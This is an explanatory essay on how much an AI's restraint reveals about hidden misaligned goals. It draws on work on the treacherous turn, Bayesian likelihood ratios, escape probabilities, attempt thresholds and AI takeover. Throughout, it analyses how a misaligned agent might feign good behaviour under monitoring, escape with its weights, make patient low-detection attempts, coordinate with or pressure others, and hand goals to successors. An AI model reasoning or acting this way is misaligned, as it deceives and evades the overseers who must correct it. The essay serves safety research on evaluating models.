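# Graded chances of successful AI defection and what partly capable models can show

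## Why an AI's restraint may say little about its motives

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Much of its evidence comes from watching how models behave on the tasks developers give them. Developers treat good behaviour as a sign that a model has no harmful aims of its own. This evidence is weaker when the model had no real chance of acting on such aims successfully, because a model with harmful aims would also have had good reason to behave well.

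Suppose a software company runs a coding agent, an AI that writes and runs programs with little supervision. The agent has permission to change the main code, read the server passwords and send new versions to customers. For a year it does nothing wrong, and engineers who go through the logs find no back doors, copied passwords or sabotaged tests.

The agent may have no inclination to do any of these things. Or it may have an aim of its own, such as copying itself onto computers outside the company's control, but hold back because a second model reads its logs, engineers review its changes, and it expects them to catch any attempt. If an attempt failed, the company would shut the agent down or retrain it, so it does its work well and waits. Its logs from that year could be identical to those of a harmless agent.

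*Defection* means an AI knowingly acting against its overseers for its own ends. It ranges from small covert acts, such as copying one password, to an attempt to take over the world. Bugs and misread instructions don't count, however much damage they do. *Restraint* means that a model had some opportunity to defect and observers saw no defection. A model therefore shows restraint even if it stole something and nobody noticed. Because the definition requires an opportunity, it excludes a model with nothing to steal and nobody to deceive. A *generation* is one release in a series of increasingly capable models. If the company replaces its agent with a stronger one each spring, each replacement is a new generation.

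Two hypotheses could explain the year without a defection. Under the misaligned hypothesis (M), the agent would defect if its chance of success were high enough. Under the aligned hypothesis (A), it would not defect even if success were certain. M covers a wide range of agents, from one that would defect at a one-in-ten chance of success to one that would wait until success was nearly certain.

### Good behaviour under both hypotheses

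The best-known version of this worry is the "treacherous turn", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (Danaher, 2015) presents it as a reply to a proposal from critics of AI risk to keep an advanced AI in a sealed, simulated environment, test it repeatedly, and release it once it has behaved benevolently often enough. Bostrom answers that a sufficiently intelligent AI would realise that its makers were testing it and would behave well in order to get out. It would show its real aims only "when the AI is strong enough that human opposition is ineffectual". It might also hide some of its abilities, so its overseers would not know how strong it was.

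Danaher compares Bostrom's argument to sceptical theism. Sceptical theists hold that people cannot infer that an evil is pointless just because it seems so, since God may have reasons beyond human understanding. Bostrom similarly argues that people cannot infer that an AI is benevolent just because it seems so. Danaher finds it unclear whether any amount of testing would satisfy Bostrom.

The problem can arise even if the AI isn't much of a schemer. The online reference entry *Treacherous Turn* explains that a weak agent may prefer cooperation and trade because they get it more of what it wants than force would. The agent could have almost any goals. Once it can take what it wants and resist its operators' attempts to shut it down, it no longer has these reasons to cooperate.

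*Epistemic Traps* (2026) formally models the coding agent's reasoning. The agent deceives when it believes the probability of detection is below a critical value. It stays safe if every belief it could come to hold lies above that value. If only some do, it is safe only while it remains pessimistic about getting away with deception, a condition the paper calls "brittle alignment". Because the modeled agent acts on its belief about detection, better monitoring may change nothing if the agent doesn't notice it.

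*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines what observers can learn from such an agent. If two hypotheses about a model's alignment assign the same probability to every set of results that a battery of tests could produce, those results alone cannot tell the hypotheses apart, even if the two predict very different behaviour elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro calls this "normative indistinguishability" and shows that it can arise when a model's behaviour depends on signs that it is being evaluated. As a demonstration, Santos-Grueiro used only ordinary supervised fine-tuning to make a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, comply perfectly when a prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation and behave differently when the same intent was implicit.

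That demonstration proves that such models can exist, not that developers have released one. But there is some evidence that the conditions for the problem occur in practice. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) cites an Anthropic analysis of a model that had a near-zero rate of misaligned behaviour on tests and often recognised that it was being tested. Santos-Grueiro does not conclude that testing is useless. Tests find violations, and passing them rules out every hypothesis under which the model would have failed, but they cannot single out A from the hypotheses that remain.

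### Weighing restraint with Bayes' rule

Indistinguishability is the extreme case. More often an observation is somewhat likelier under one hypothesis than under the other, and Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability theory that governs how beliefs should change with evidence, gives the size of the change. It is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of A against M are the probability of A divided by the probability of M, so that odds of 1:1 mean an even chance of each. The likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under the other. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) calls the odds ratio rule, the odds after an observation equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. With E standing for the observation:

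P(A given E) / P(M given E) = (P(A) / P(M)) × (P(E given A) / P(E given M))

Suppose an engineer at the software company begins the year with no idea whether the agent is aligned, and so starts with odds of 1:1. An aligned agent would certainly get through the year without an observed defection. The engineer thinks a misaligned agent would have had an even chance of trying something that the reviewers noticed, so the probability that they would see nothing is one half. If they see nothing all year, the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by one half, or 2, in favour of alignment. The odds that the agent is aligned rise from 1:1 to 2:1, and the chance that it is misaligned falls from one in two to one in three.

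Now suppose instead that a misaligned agent would certainly have held back, as in a treacherous turn. Restraint then has probability 1 under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the engineer still assigns M a one-in-two chance at the end of the year. Even thousands of pages of clean logs would not support either hypothesis, because they are equally likely under both.

The starting odds also matter. A more suspicious colleague who starts at 9:1 for M and accepts the same ratio of 2 ends at 9:2, which is still an 82 percent chance that the agent is misaligned. The likelihood ratio is the more useful thing to argue over, because the two engineers can agree on how strongly the year's evidence favors alignment even though they disagree about the agent.

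Ratios from separate observations multiply if the observations are independent under each hypothesis, meaning that once one assumes M or assumes A, the result of one observation does not change the probability of the next. Arbital's online tutorial *Bayes' rule* works through five independent observations that each favour a hypothesis by 2:1. Together they move the odds from 1:1 to 32:1, which raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50 percent to about 97 percent. If the hypothesis is A, the chance of M falls to one in 33.

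Taking the logarithm of each ratio turns the multiplication into addition. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A ratio of 2 gives one bit, a ratio of 4 gives two, and a ratio of 1, which is no evidence, gives zero. Five ratios of 2 add up to five bits. The scale is useful for weak evidence, which is easy to dismiss one piece at a time. A ratio of 1.05 gives about 0.07 bits and would hardly change anyone's mind, but fourteen independent observations of that strength add up to roughly one bit, as much as the engineer's whole year.

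Independence is a strong condition, and it easily fails for the coding agent. If a misaligned agent decides in January that the reviewers would catch it, and nothing about the reviewers changes, it will behave in February for the same reason, and the remaining months will add almost no evidence. An observer who counted 365 days without an incident as 365 pieces of evidence would become very confident based on a single decision by the agent.

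### Before and After

Much of the discussion of AI takeover assumes that an AI either could take over if it tried or could not, though likelihood ratios do not require so sharp a division. Overseers can safely test an AI that could not take over, since they would survive an attempt and learn from it, but its restraint reveals little because it had nothing to gain by trying. The conduct of an AI that could take over would reveal a great deal, but if it did try, the evidence would come too late for anyone to use.

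The usual term for being able to succeed is a *decisive strategic advantage*. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry of that name defines it as strategic superiority great enough for an agent to achieve complete world domination. Whether an agent has it depends on its surroundings, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It is also a high bar, and an AI could cause a catastrophe without meeting it, for example by destroying most of humanity and itself in the process.

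The advantage need not belong to one AI. In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes this advantage roughly as the ability to kill or disempower all humans, and distinguishes a single AI that could do so alone from several that could do so by coordinating. Carlsmith adds cases in which many AIs seek power over the same period, short or long, without coordinating, and humans lose control as a result of their combined activity. A coding agent that could achieve nothing by itself might therefore still be part of a group that could disempower humans.

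Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares most clearly describe a sharp division in AI development, between Before and After, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A commenter on the LessWrong post *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes their definition of Before, in which the AI is not powerful enough to kill everyone and cannot resist attempts to change its goals. In After, a superintelligence must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. Developers have to align the AI in Before, and the alignment has to carry over to After.

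The book's online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, illustrates the difficulty with someone who is thinking of making a co-worker, Bob, dictator of the country. They could first make Bob the mock dictator of a town and see whether he abuses the position. But the townspeople are watching, and they can still beat Bob up and refuse him the job. As dictator of the country, he could order the army to intimidate parliament, which is a very different option, and his good conduct in the town is weak evidence of whether he would take it.

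Yudkowsky and Soares consider two ways around the problem. Researchers might trick a weaker AI into believing that it could win, and train it not to take the opportunity. They reply that this AI would be dumb enough to fall for the trick, and that hearing about a weapon differs from having built one and understanding it in detail. Alternatively, researchers might read an AI's internal states and predict what it would do with a real opportunity. That prediction would rest on a theory of how the AI thinks and how that changes as it becomes more capable, and the theory would get its first full test only when an AI had a real opportunity to win.

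In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith calls the underlying problem "generalization without room for mistakes", because developers need AIs to reject catastrophically dangerous options and cannot safely test for that directly. People dispute whether crossing from Before to After changes an AI's situation as much as Yudkowsky and Soares believe. Even if we accept their division, it is unclear where the coding agent belongs, since it probably could not take over anything but might, with some luck, get a copy of itself off its developer's computers.

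In a footnote to the earlier essay, Carlsmith concedes that success is a matter of probability. There may be no particular moment when an AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, only a succession of systems that are each likelier to succeed than the last. Most of the models that anyone can study would then be neither certain to fail nor certain to succeed. If the coding agent had a 5 percent chance of escaping with its copy, or a 40 percent chance, how far should its quiet year move the odds between A and M? Several generations of models may each supply a little evidence of this kind, but it is unclear whether that evidence is strong when combined or mostly redundant. Developers also have limited time and staff for examining models, so they need to know whether to look most closely at the weak generations, which can do little harm, or at those for which defection has begun to look worth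 trying.

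## Chance of success as a matter of degree

A 5 percent chance of success means little unless we specify the AI's goal, how long it has, and how many copies are trying. The coding agent might have an even chance of copying a password file this week, a 5 percent chance of copying itself to an outside server this year, and practically no chance of taking over a government.

Developers have to settle the same questions before they can quantify risk. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer could argue that its AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The developer first replaces that broad claim with specific ones, such as that no model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) will leave the company's servers. It also sets a deployment window, the period the argument has to cover. Then it assesses what small groups of systems could do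 by themselves and, separately, what those groups could do together.

The *actual chance of success*, p, is the probability that a defection would achieve its aim if the AI tried it. Unless stated otherwise, p here is for one attempt by one copy of the coding agent to get its weights off the company's computers.

### Actual and believed chances

The *believed chance of success*, q, is the AI's own estimate of p. The danger to the company depends on p, which determines what happens if the AI acts. But the AI decides whether to act based on q, so the evidence from its restraint depends on q.

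Suppose the second model that reads the agent's logs crashes and nobody notices. The agent's chance of escaping rises to 60 percent, but it still expects the log reader to catch it and puts its chance at 2 percent. If it doesn't try to escape, the engineers learn almost nothing about its motives, even though it could probably have escaped. Suppose instead that the engineers plant a fake password and convince the agent that nobody is watching. The agent puts its chance at 60 percent when it is really zero. If it still doesn't try, its restraint is much better evidence about its motives, and the engineers took little risk to get it.

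Engineers can estimate p by experiment. Clymer and colleagues suggest listing the best strategies available to an AI, building mock environments for them, and counting how often the AI succeeds and how often the overseers catch it. These counts do not measure q, which depends on what the AI has noticed about its surroundings and how well it reasons about them. More capable models should generally make better estimates, which would bring q closer to p, but they can still be wrong about a monitor they have never seen.

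### Why p can rise steeply

An escape takes several steps. The agent might have to find the right credentials, get the weights past the network limits, rent a server, start running there, and avoid being noticed until it has finished. If these five steps are independent and the agent succeeds at each with probability r, its chance of escaping is p = r⁵. That is 0.03 at r = 0.5, 0.17 at r = 0.7, 0.59 at r = 0.9 and 0.95 at r = 0.99.

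If reliability on each step rose from 0.7 to 0.9 between two successive models, the newer one would be three and a half times as likely to escape. An engineer who tested the steps separately would see a solid but unremarkable improvement.

The steps of a real plan are rarely equally hard. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents perform in the company's own AI research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeed on 79 percent of checks on training runs but fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. If the two were independent, a plan that needed one task of each kind would work about 20 percent of the time. Perfecting the checks would raise that only to 25 percent. When one step is much harder than the rest, the plan's chance of success stays low until the model improves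 at that step.

The steps may also depend on each other. If the log reader has crashed, several steps become easier at once, and p is higher than r⁵. In the extreme case, all five succeed or fail together and p equals r.

### How many generations fall in between

A common way to model a chance that grows with capability is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that starts near 0, rises through one half and levels off near 1. With x for capability, x₀ for the capability at which the chance is even, and k for the slope, the curve is

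log(p / (1 − p)) = k(x − x₀)

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. It is −2.2 at p = 0.1, where the odds are 1 to 9, and +2.2 at p = 0.9. Capability therefore has to grow by 4.4/k units for p to rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

If each release adds one unit of capability, about four generations fall in this middle band, between 10 and 90 percent, when k = 1, and about one does when k = 4. At k = 8 the band is about half a unit wide, so developers could easily go from a model that would almost certainly fail to one that would almost certainly succeed without releasing anything in between. Smaller and more frequent releases would put more generations in the band. A *near-threshold generation* is one whose chance of success is well above zero and well below certainty, and the 10 and 90 percent limits are a convenient way to mark this range. Going from 1 to 10 percent takes another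 2.4/k units, which matter if some misaligned AIs would act at odds that low.

Chains of steps narrow the band only modestly. If reliability r at each of five steps follows a logistic curve with k = 1, the chance of success p = r^5 reaches 10 percent at r = 0.63 and 90 percent at r = 0.98. Those points are 3.3 units of capability apart, compared with 4.4 for a single step, and no number of additional steps narrows the band below about 3 units. A long chain has a bigger effect on how much capability success requires. With five steps, reaching a 50 percent chance of success takes about two units more capability than with one.

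### Measured success on software tasks

Nobody has measured k for escapes. The best-known measurements of graded capability come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and cover ordinary software work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times human experts on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs an AI agent on each task six times, and fits a logistic curve to the agent's successes against the human times. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, not the AI's working time, which is usually much shorter than a person's.

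Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of completing a task, t is the time a human takes, α reflects the model's ability, and β is the amount by which the log odds fall each time the task length doubles.

Two points on the curve determine β. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success and 25 minutes at 80 percent. These lengths are about two and a half doublings apart, which makes β about 0.57. The middle band is then 4.4/0.57, or nearly eight, doublings wide. On this curve, GPT-5 would succeed 90 percent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes and 10 percent on tasks of about 34 hours.

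METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in the update, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If the slope is still close to GPT-5's, the success rate on a task of fixed length takes about 28 months to rise from 10 to 90 percent. A developer that released a model every four months would release seven in that time.

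Seven is probably too many for any particular task, because the curve averages over tasks of the same length. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across 26 AIs. All of an AI's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83 percent of cases, whereas independent runs would have agreed only about 60 percent of the time. Much of the curve's smoothness therefore comes from mixing tasks a model can do with tasks it can't. An escape from one company's servers is a single task, so p could go from low to high within a couple of releases. An engineer who doesn't know whether the agent can escape might reasonably say 50 percent, while the agent may have a much better idea.

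The horizons are also less certain than their rate of growth. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At GPT-5's slope, that would change a predicted success rate of 50 percent to 34 or 66 percent. Choices in the analysis matter more as fewer tasks are hard enough to test the models. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on the model's capabilities.

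Each doubling of the task length an AI can handle does not represent the same gain in capability. Nguyen and Fithian estimate that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AIs, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A count of generations that treats every doubling as one step therefore counts unequal gains as equal.

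A time horizon is not an estimate of p for defection, even for a defection that consists mostly of programming. METR (2026) noted in January that its tasks were self-contained and that none involved back-and-forth work with a person. The November update added more open-ended tasks, and models did worse on those that called for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Work inside companies is also messier than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that, at 80 percent success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long as OpenAI's and Google's figures for their own work. An escaping agent would also face people and monitors trying to stop it.

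### Trying more than once

An agent that fails one of METR's tasks gets another run, but a coding agent that fails to escape may lose its only chance, or it may go unnoticed and try again. If it could make n independent attempts, each with probability p of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a hundred attempts at 1 percent each, that chance would be 63 percent.

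Clymer and colleagues reject this formula for AI systems, partly because developers react to the failures they see. They consider a deliberately strict policy under which the developer withdraws all its AI systems as soon as it catches one clear and competent attempt. Let s be the probability that an attempt succeeds and c the probability that the overseers catch it. If neither happens, the AI tries again. The chance that it eventually succeeds before anyone catches it is

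s + (1 − s − c)s + (1 − s − c)²s + … = s / (s + c)

Suppose an AI can keep trying to defect until it succeeds or is caught, and each attempt has a chance s of success and a chance c of capture. Its chance of eventually succeeding is s/(s + c). If s is 1 percent and c is 9 percent, that chance is 10 percent. If both are 0.1 percent, it is 50 percent, although any single attempt would almost certainly fail. A patient AI's prospects therefore depend on the ratio of s to c, and weak attempts that nobody would notice can give it a better chance than a bold one.

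An agent can be this patient only while it is deployed. In the second example, the chance of success would be about 9 percent after a hundred attempts and 43 percent after a thousand. A company that replaces its agent every year therefore lowers each generation's total chance of success, unless one generation can leave something useful for the next.

The formula treats attempts as independent, but Clymer and colleagues explain that they are not, because an AI that tries and escapes notice may learn about the controls, which raises its chance the next time. It might find out, for instance, that nobody reads the logs on Sundays. To allow for this, they suggest giving the AI a generous number of failed practice attempts before measuring how often it succeeds. They also expect real developers to respond less drastically than the strict policy assumes, perhaps by withdrawing some systems or spending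 more on monitoring. In that case capture does not end the sequence of attempts, and s/(s + c) could be too low.

Dependence can also work against the AI. If an escape fails because the model lacks some skill, its copies will probably fail for the same reason, as the matching results in METR's repeated runs suggest. A hundred copies might therefore do little better than one.

### Several AIs acting together

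Some strategies require a group of AIs. Clymer and colleagues describe AIs that launch many attacks at once, before developers can respond to the first. AIs that run hospitals or power grids might threaten to stop work unless people help them escape. A large group might also pool its knowledge to develop a weapon that no member could build alone. Testing for these abilities is hard, since a developer can't easily train a thousand agents to seize a mock company. Clymer and colleagues propose measuring how research quality improves as the number of AIs goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000, and monitoring communication for the secret messages that a joint attack would need.

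For takeover, Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage, which differ in how hard they are to avoid.

| Kind of advantage | What a takeover would require | Carlsmith's view of the prospects for avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI tries, without help from others | Possible, if the rest of the world stays powerful enough relative to each AI |
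| Coordination | A group of AIs is able to coordinate and does so | Harder, because people will probably need AIs to keep other AIs in check |
| Short-term correlation | Many AIs seek power within a short period, even without coordinating | Harder still, because preventing coordination is not enough |
| Long-term correlation | Many AIs seek power over a long period, even without coordinating | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have more time to notice and correct each case |

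AIs that have never communicated could still act at about the same time. Carlsmith mentions a war or natural disaster that makes society more vulnerable, which would improve every AI's chance of success at once. One AI's visible attempt could do the same, and others might join it, hoping to share in the result.

An agent's believed chance of success, q, therefore depends partly on what it expects other AIs to do. Suppose the coding agent is considering a larger attack that has a 1 percent chance of success if the agent acts alone and a 60 percent chance if the other AIs join. If it thinks there is a 10 percent chance that they will join, q is about 7 percent. If it then sees another AI attack first and comes to think there is a 50 percent chance that the rest will follow, q rises to about 30 percent, even though the agent's own abilities and the controls around it have not changed.

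## How a chance of success becomes a decision to act or wait

Whether the coding agent joins an attack at a 7 or 30 percent chance of success depends on what it wants and what it has to lose. Two agents that believe they have the same chance of success, q, could make opposite choices.

### The attempt threshold

In a 2025 essay on when AIs would seek power, Carlsmith treats the decision as a comparison between the AI's best way of going rogue and its best harmless option. The result depends on the AI's estimate of its chance of success and on four attitudes: how much it values the power it would win (ambition), how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it (inhibition), how much it dislikes trying and failing (failure aversion), and how content it is with the harmless option (satisfaction).

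Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could either keep her job or hack her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million. If she succeeds, she will have lied and stolen, and she will have to move abroad and live under another name. If she fails, the police may catch her.

If the AI maximises expected value, these factors fit into one formula. Let Vs be the value it places on a successful defection, after subtracting whatever it dislikes about the path. Let Vf be its value for a failed attempt and Vb its value for the best harmless option. On average an attempt is worth qVs + (1 − q)Vf, which exceeds Vb when q is above

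q* = (Vb − Vf) / (Vs − Vf)

The *attempt threshold* is the lowest believed chance of success at which the AI would act. Suppose an employee believes she has an even chance of success, and she values success at 1, keeping her job at 0.3 and failure at 0. Her threshold is 0.3, so she acts. If failure means prison and she values that at −1, her threshold rises to 1.3/2, or 0.65, so she keeps her job.

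Inhibition lowers Vs. If guilt and life on the run would halve the money's value to her, Vs falls to 0.5, and her threshold is 0.6 even without the threat of prison. If they would reduce it by more than 70 percent, success is worth less to her than her job, and she would not steal even if she were certain to succeed. The aligned hypothesis, A, describes an AI that values success less than not defecting, for every defection open to it. Such an AI could still have aims quite different from its developers'.

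Thresholds can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) imagines a model that wants as many paperclips as possible. It could make at most a dozen before its developers caught and modified it, or it could wait and perhaps take part in a takeover that would let it make 10⁷⁰. If failure would leave it with nothing, waiting is the better choice at any chance of success above about 10⁻⁶⁹. Another model might want only one paperclip and use a galaxy's resources just to check that the paperclip was there. If the harmless option gives this model 99 percent of what it wants, a takeover attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 99 percent.

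Older arguments about AI takeover could mostly ignore these differences because, as Carlsmith points out, they assumed an AI that could take over very easily and in many ways. Such an AI hardly needs to worry about failure, and it can probably find a path that avoids its inhibitions. Slightly preferring the result to the harmless option would be enough for it to attempt a takeover. For an AI with a 30 percent chance of success, it matters a great deal how bad failure would be and how much better success would be than the harmless option.

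The harmless option is also worth less to an AI that expects its developers to shut it down. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that earns a fixed reward at each time step until humans shut it down, and values each step 1 percent less than the one before. If the chance of shutdown is 1 percent per step, permanent cooperation is worth about 50 steps' reward, while seizing control at once is worth 99, minus the losses from the takeover.

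Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, so the AI either attacks immediately or never does. If takeovers can fail, failure is worth nothing to the AI, and attacking has no other drawbacks, Saklakov's numbers imply that the AI would attack once its chance of success exceeds about 0.51. This threshold would rise to 0.92 if the chance of shutdown were 0.1 percent per step, and fall to 0.09 if it were 10 percent. Replacing models often therefore gives each model less time to succeed but more reason to attempt a takeover with a low chance of success.

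### Graded odds and abrupt choices

An AI's behaviour can change abruptly even when its chance of success rises gradually. An AI that maximises expected value exactly and has a threshold of 0.3 does nothing at q = 0.05 or q = 0.29, but acts at q = 0.31. Copies with the same values and information would all switch at the same point, so running more of them would not smooth the change. Engineers watching a series of such models would see no gradual increase in attempts as q approached the threshold.

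The engineers don't know where the threshold is, however, so they can only assign probabilities to its possible values. The *threshold distribution*, F(q), is the observer's probability that a misaligned AI's threshold is q or lower. Suppose an engineer is confident that a misaligned agent would have Vs = 1 and Vb = 0.3, but doesn't know how much it would mind failing. She considers values of 0, −1 and −4 for Vf equally likely, which gives thresholds of 0.30, 0.65 and 0.86. Then F is zero at q = 0.2, one third at 0.5, two thirds at 0.7 and 1 at 0.9. If she considered more values of Vf, F could rise more gradually, even though each possible agent would still switch abruptly at its own threshold.

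For an AI that chooses without noise, F(q) is also the *attempt probability* a, the probability that a misaligned AI of a given generation tries to defect. People who expect misaligned AIs to have insatiable goals should put most of F at low values of q. Those who expect modest goals, or a strong fear of failure, should put most of it near 1. The two groups can disagree about F even if they fully agree about a model's capabilities.

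A developer's policies can shift it too. Suppose a company used to delete the weights of any model it caught defecting and now promises to store them. If the promise raises Vf from −1 to 0 for an agent that minds deletion, the agent's threshold drops from 0.65 to 0.3. The company may have other good reasons for the promise, but engineers who relied on their old estimate of F would underestimate the chance of an attempt.

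### Noisy choice

Behaviour can also be graded because the AI itself is inconsistent. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can do different things in the same situation. A common model of noisy choice is the logit rule. If U is the expected value of an attempt, the AI tries on a given occasion with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(U − Vb)/τ))

where τ measures the noise. Take the AI with Vs = 1, Vb = 0.3 and Vf = 0, and set τ to 0.1. It tries 12 percent of the time at q = 0.1, 27 percent at 0.2, 50 percent at its threshold of 0.3, and 73 percent at 0.4. With τ at 0.02, it tries only 0.7 percent of the time at q = 0.2, and its behaviour is close to an abrupt switch.

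A 27 percent chance of an attempt grows with repeated opportunities if it comes from noise in the agent's choices, but not if it comes from the observer's ignorance. Suppose choices are free of noise and F(0.2) is 0.27. There is a 27 percent chance that the agent tries at its first opportunity, and otherwise it never tries while q stays at 0.2, so the chance of an attempt is still 27 percent after ten opportunities. If the 27 percent comes from noise that is independent on each occasion, the chance of at least one attempt rises to 96 percent after ten opportunities. Even at 0.7 percent per occasion, a hundred opportunities give an almost even chance of at least one attempt, so a misaligned AI with noisy choices would have trouble going a year without one.

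In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of real models' error is inconsistent. They generally ran each question at least 30 times with different random seeds and split the error into bias, the consistent part, and variance, the part that changes from run to run. A model that always chooses the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question has only bias, while one whose choices vary widely between runs has a lot of variance. Their measure, error-incoherence, is variance as a share of total error, from 0 to 1.

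The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs scored by automatic tests, and questions about AI risk. On all the tasks, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The extra time needed for harder questions did not fully explain this. Hägele and colleagues split the runs on each science question or software task at the median length, and errors were substantially more incoherent in the longer runs, although average scores were similar.

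Larger models were not reliably more consistent. Larger Qwen3 models made less incoherent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions were just as incoherent or more so, though this last trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards a target. As their size increased, these models improved faster at aiming for the right target than at moving towards it steadily.

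Averaging several answers did help. The researchers took 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question, averaged them in groups of up to 32, and found that variance fell in inverse proportion to group size. An agent acting in the world can rarely do this, because it can't take many different actions and then average them.

Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. If misaligned AIs are this erratic, we should expect some to try to defect even when their chance of success is well below the level at which acting would serve their goals better than waiting.

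The study supports that only indirectly. Error-incoherence measures the make-up of errors, not how often they occur, so a model that almost never errs could still score 1. The score doesn't provide an estimate of τ. The method also needs a known right answer, which Hägele and colleagues acknowledge limits what it can reveal about hidden goals. They did this work in the summer of 2025, on models far weaker than today's.

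Noise would affect whether an attempt succeeds as well as when it happens. Carlsmith lists coherent execution among the conditions for dangerous power-seeking, because an AI that abandons its plan halfway will achieve little. In a five-step escape, the agent must still be trying to escape at the fifth step. The models most likely to try at bad odds may therefore also be the most likely to carry out the attempt badly.

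### Waiting for a better chance

An AI can also postpone an attempt. In the simplest case, failure and inaction are both worth 0, so the AI has nothing to lose and a threshold of 0. It may still do better by leaving the attempt to a stronger successor, provided that the successor has the same goal. Let s be the chance that its goal survives to the next generation. The AI waits if

s × q(next) > q(now)

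If q is 0.2 now and will be 0.4 in the next generation, the break-even value of s is 0.5. Waiting in effect becomes the best harmless option, and its value depends on how fast the AI expects its successors to improve. The attempt threshold rises with that value.

When several generations are still to come, the AI has to discount each later chance of success for the risk that its goal is lost in one of the handovers before then. Suppose five successive generations would have chances of 5, 20, 40, 70 and 90 percent. An AI whose goal is likely to survive each handover would wait much longer than one whose goal is unlikely to.

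| Chance that the goal survives each handover | Generation that acts | Its chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | First | 5% |
| 0.4 | Second | 20% |
| 0.6 | Fourth | 70% |
| 0.9 | Fifth | 90% |

Fear of failure makes waiting more attractive. If q is 0.6 now and 0.8 in the next generation, an AI that values failure at 0 waits when s is above 0.75. If it values failure at −1, an attempt is worth 0.2 now and 0.6 in the next generation, so it waits when s is above one third.

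The rule also assumes that a failed attempt leaves the successor with no chance. Suppose instead that the successor is certain to share the goal and that developers would not respond to a failure. If the chance of success is 20 percent now and 40 percent for the successor, trying in both generations succeeds 52 percent of the time, while waiting succeeds 40 percent of the time, so the AI should try now. Waiting is better only if a failure would cut the successor's chance below 25 percent. Developers who are known to respond forcefully to failed attempts therefore give patient AIs a reason not to make any, and may get less warning as a result.

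### The case for acting early

Retraining is one reason to think s could be low. An AI might try to protect its goal by performing well, so that training won't change it. But training keeps adjusting the model, and Carlsmith thinks it plausible that these adjustments would change the goal too. Once the model performs well whatever its goal is, nothing in the training process preserves the particular goal it has.

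A model's goal may also have to survive more than one training run. Carlsmith imagines that GPT-6 cannot escape but that GPT-8 will be able to. To pass its goal on to GPT-8, GPT-6 might have to influence GPT-7's training, and GPT-7 would then have to influence GPT-8's, both while being monitored. If each handover has a 70 percent chance of preserving the goal, the chance that the goal survives both is 49 percent.

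The developer might also drop the model for reasons unrelated to its behaviour, such as a competitor's better product or a change of management. Another AI with different goals might take over first. Even if the model's goal survives, a later takeover may do less to advance it. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a model from a second-tier company expects a general AI uprising within a few years, but thinks so many other AIs will be competing for power by then that its own values would get little or none of it.

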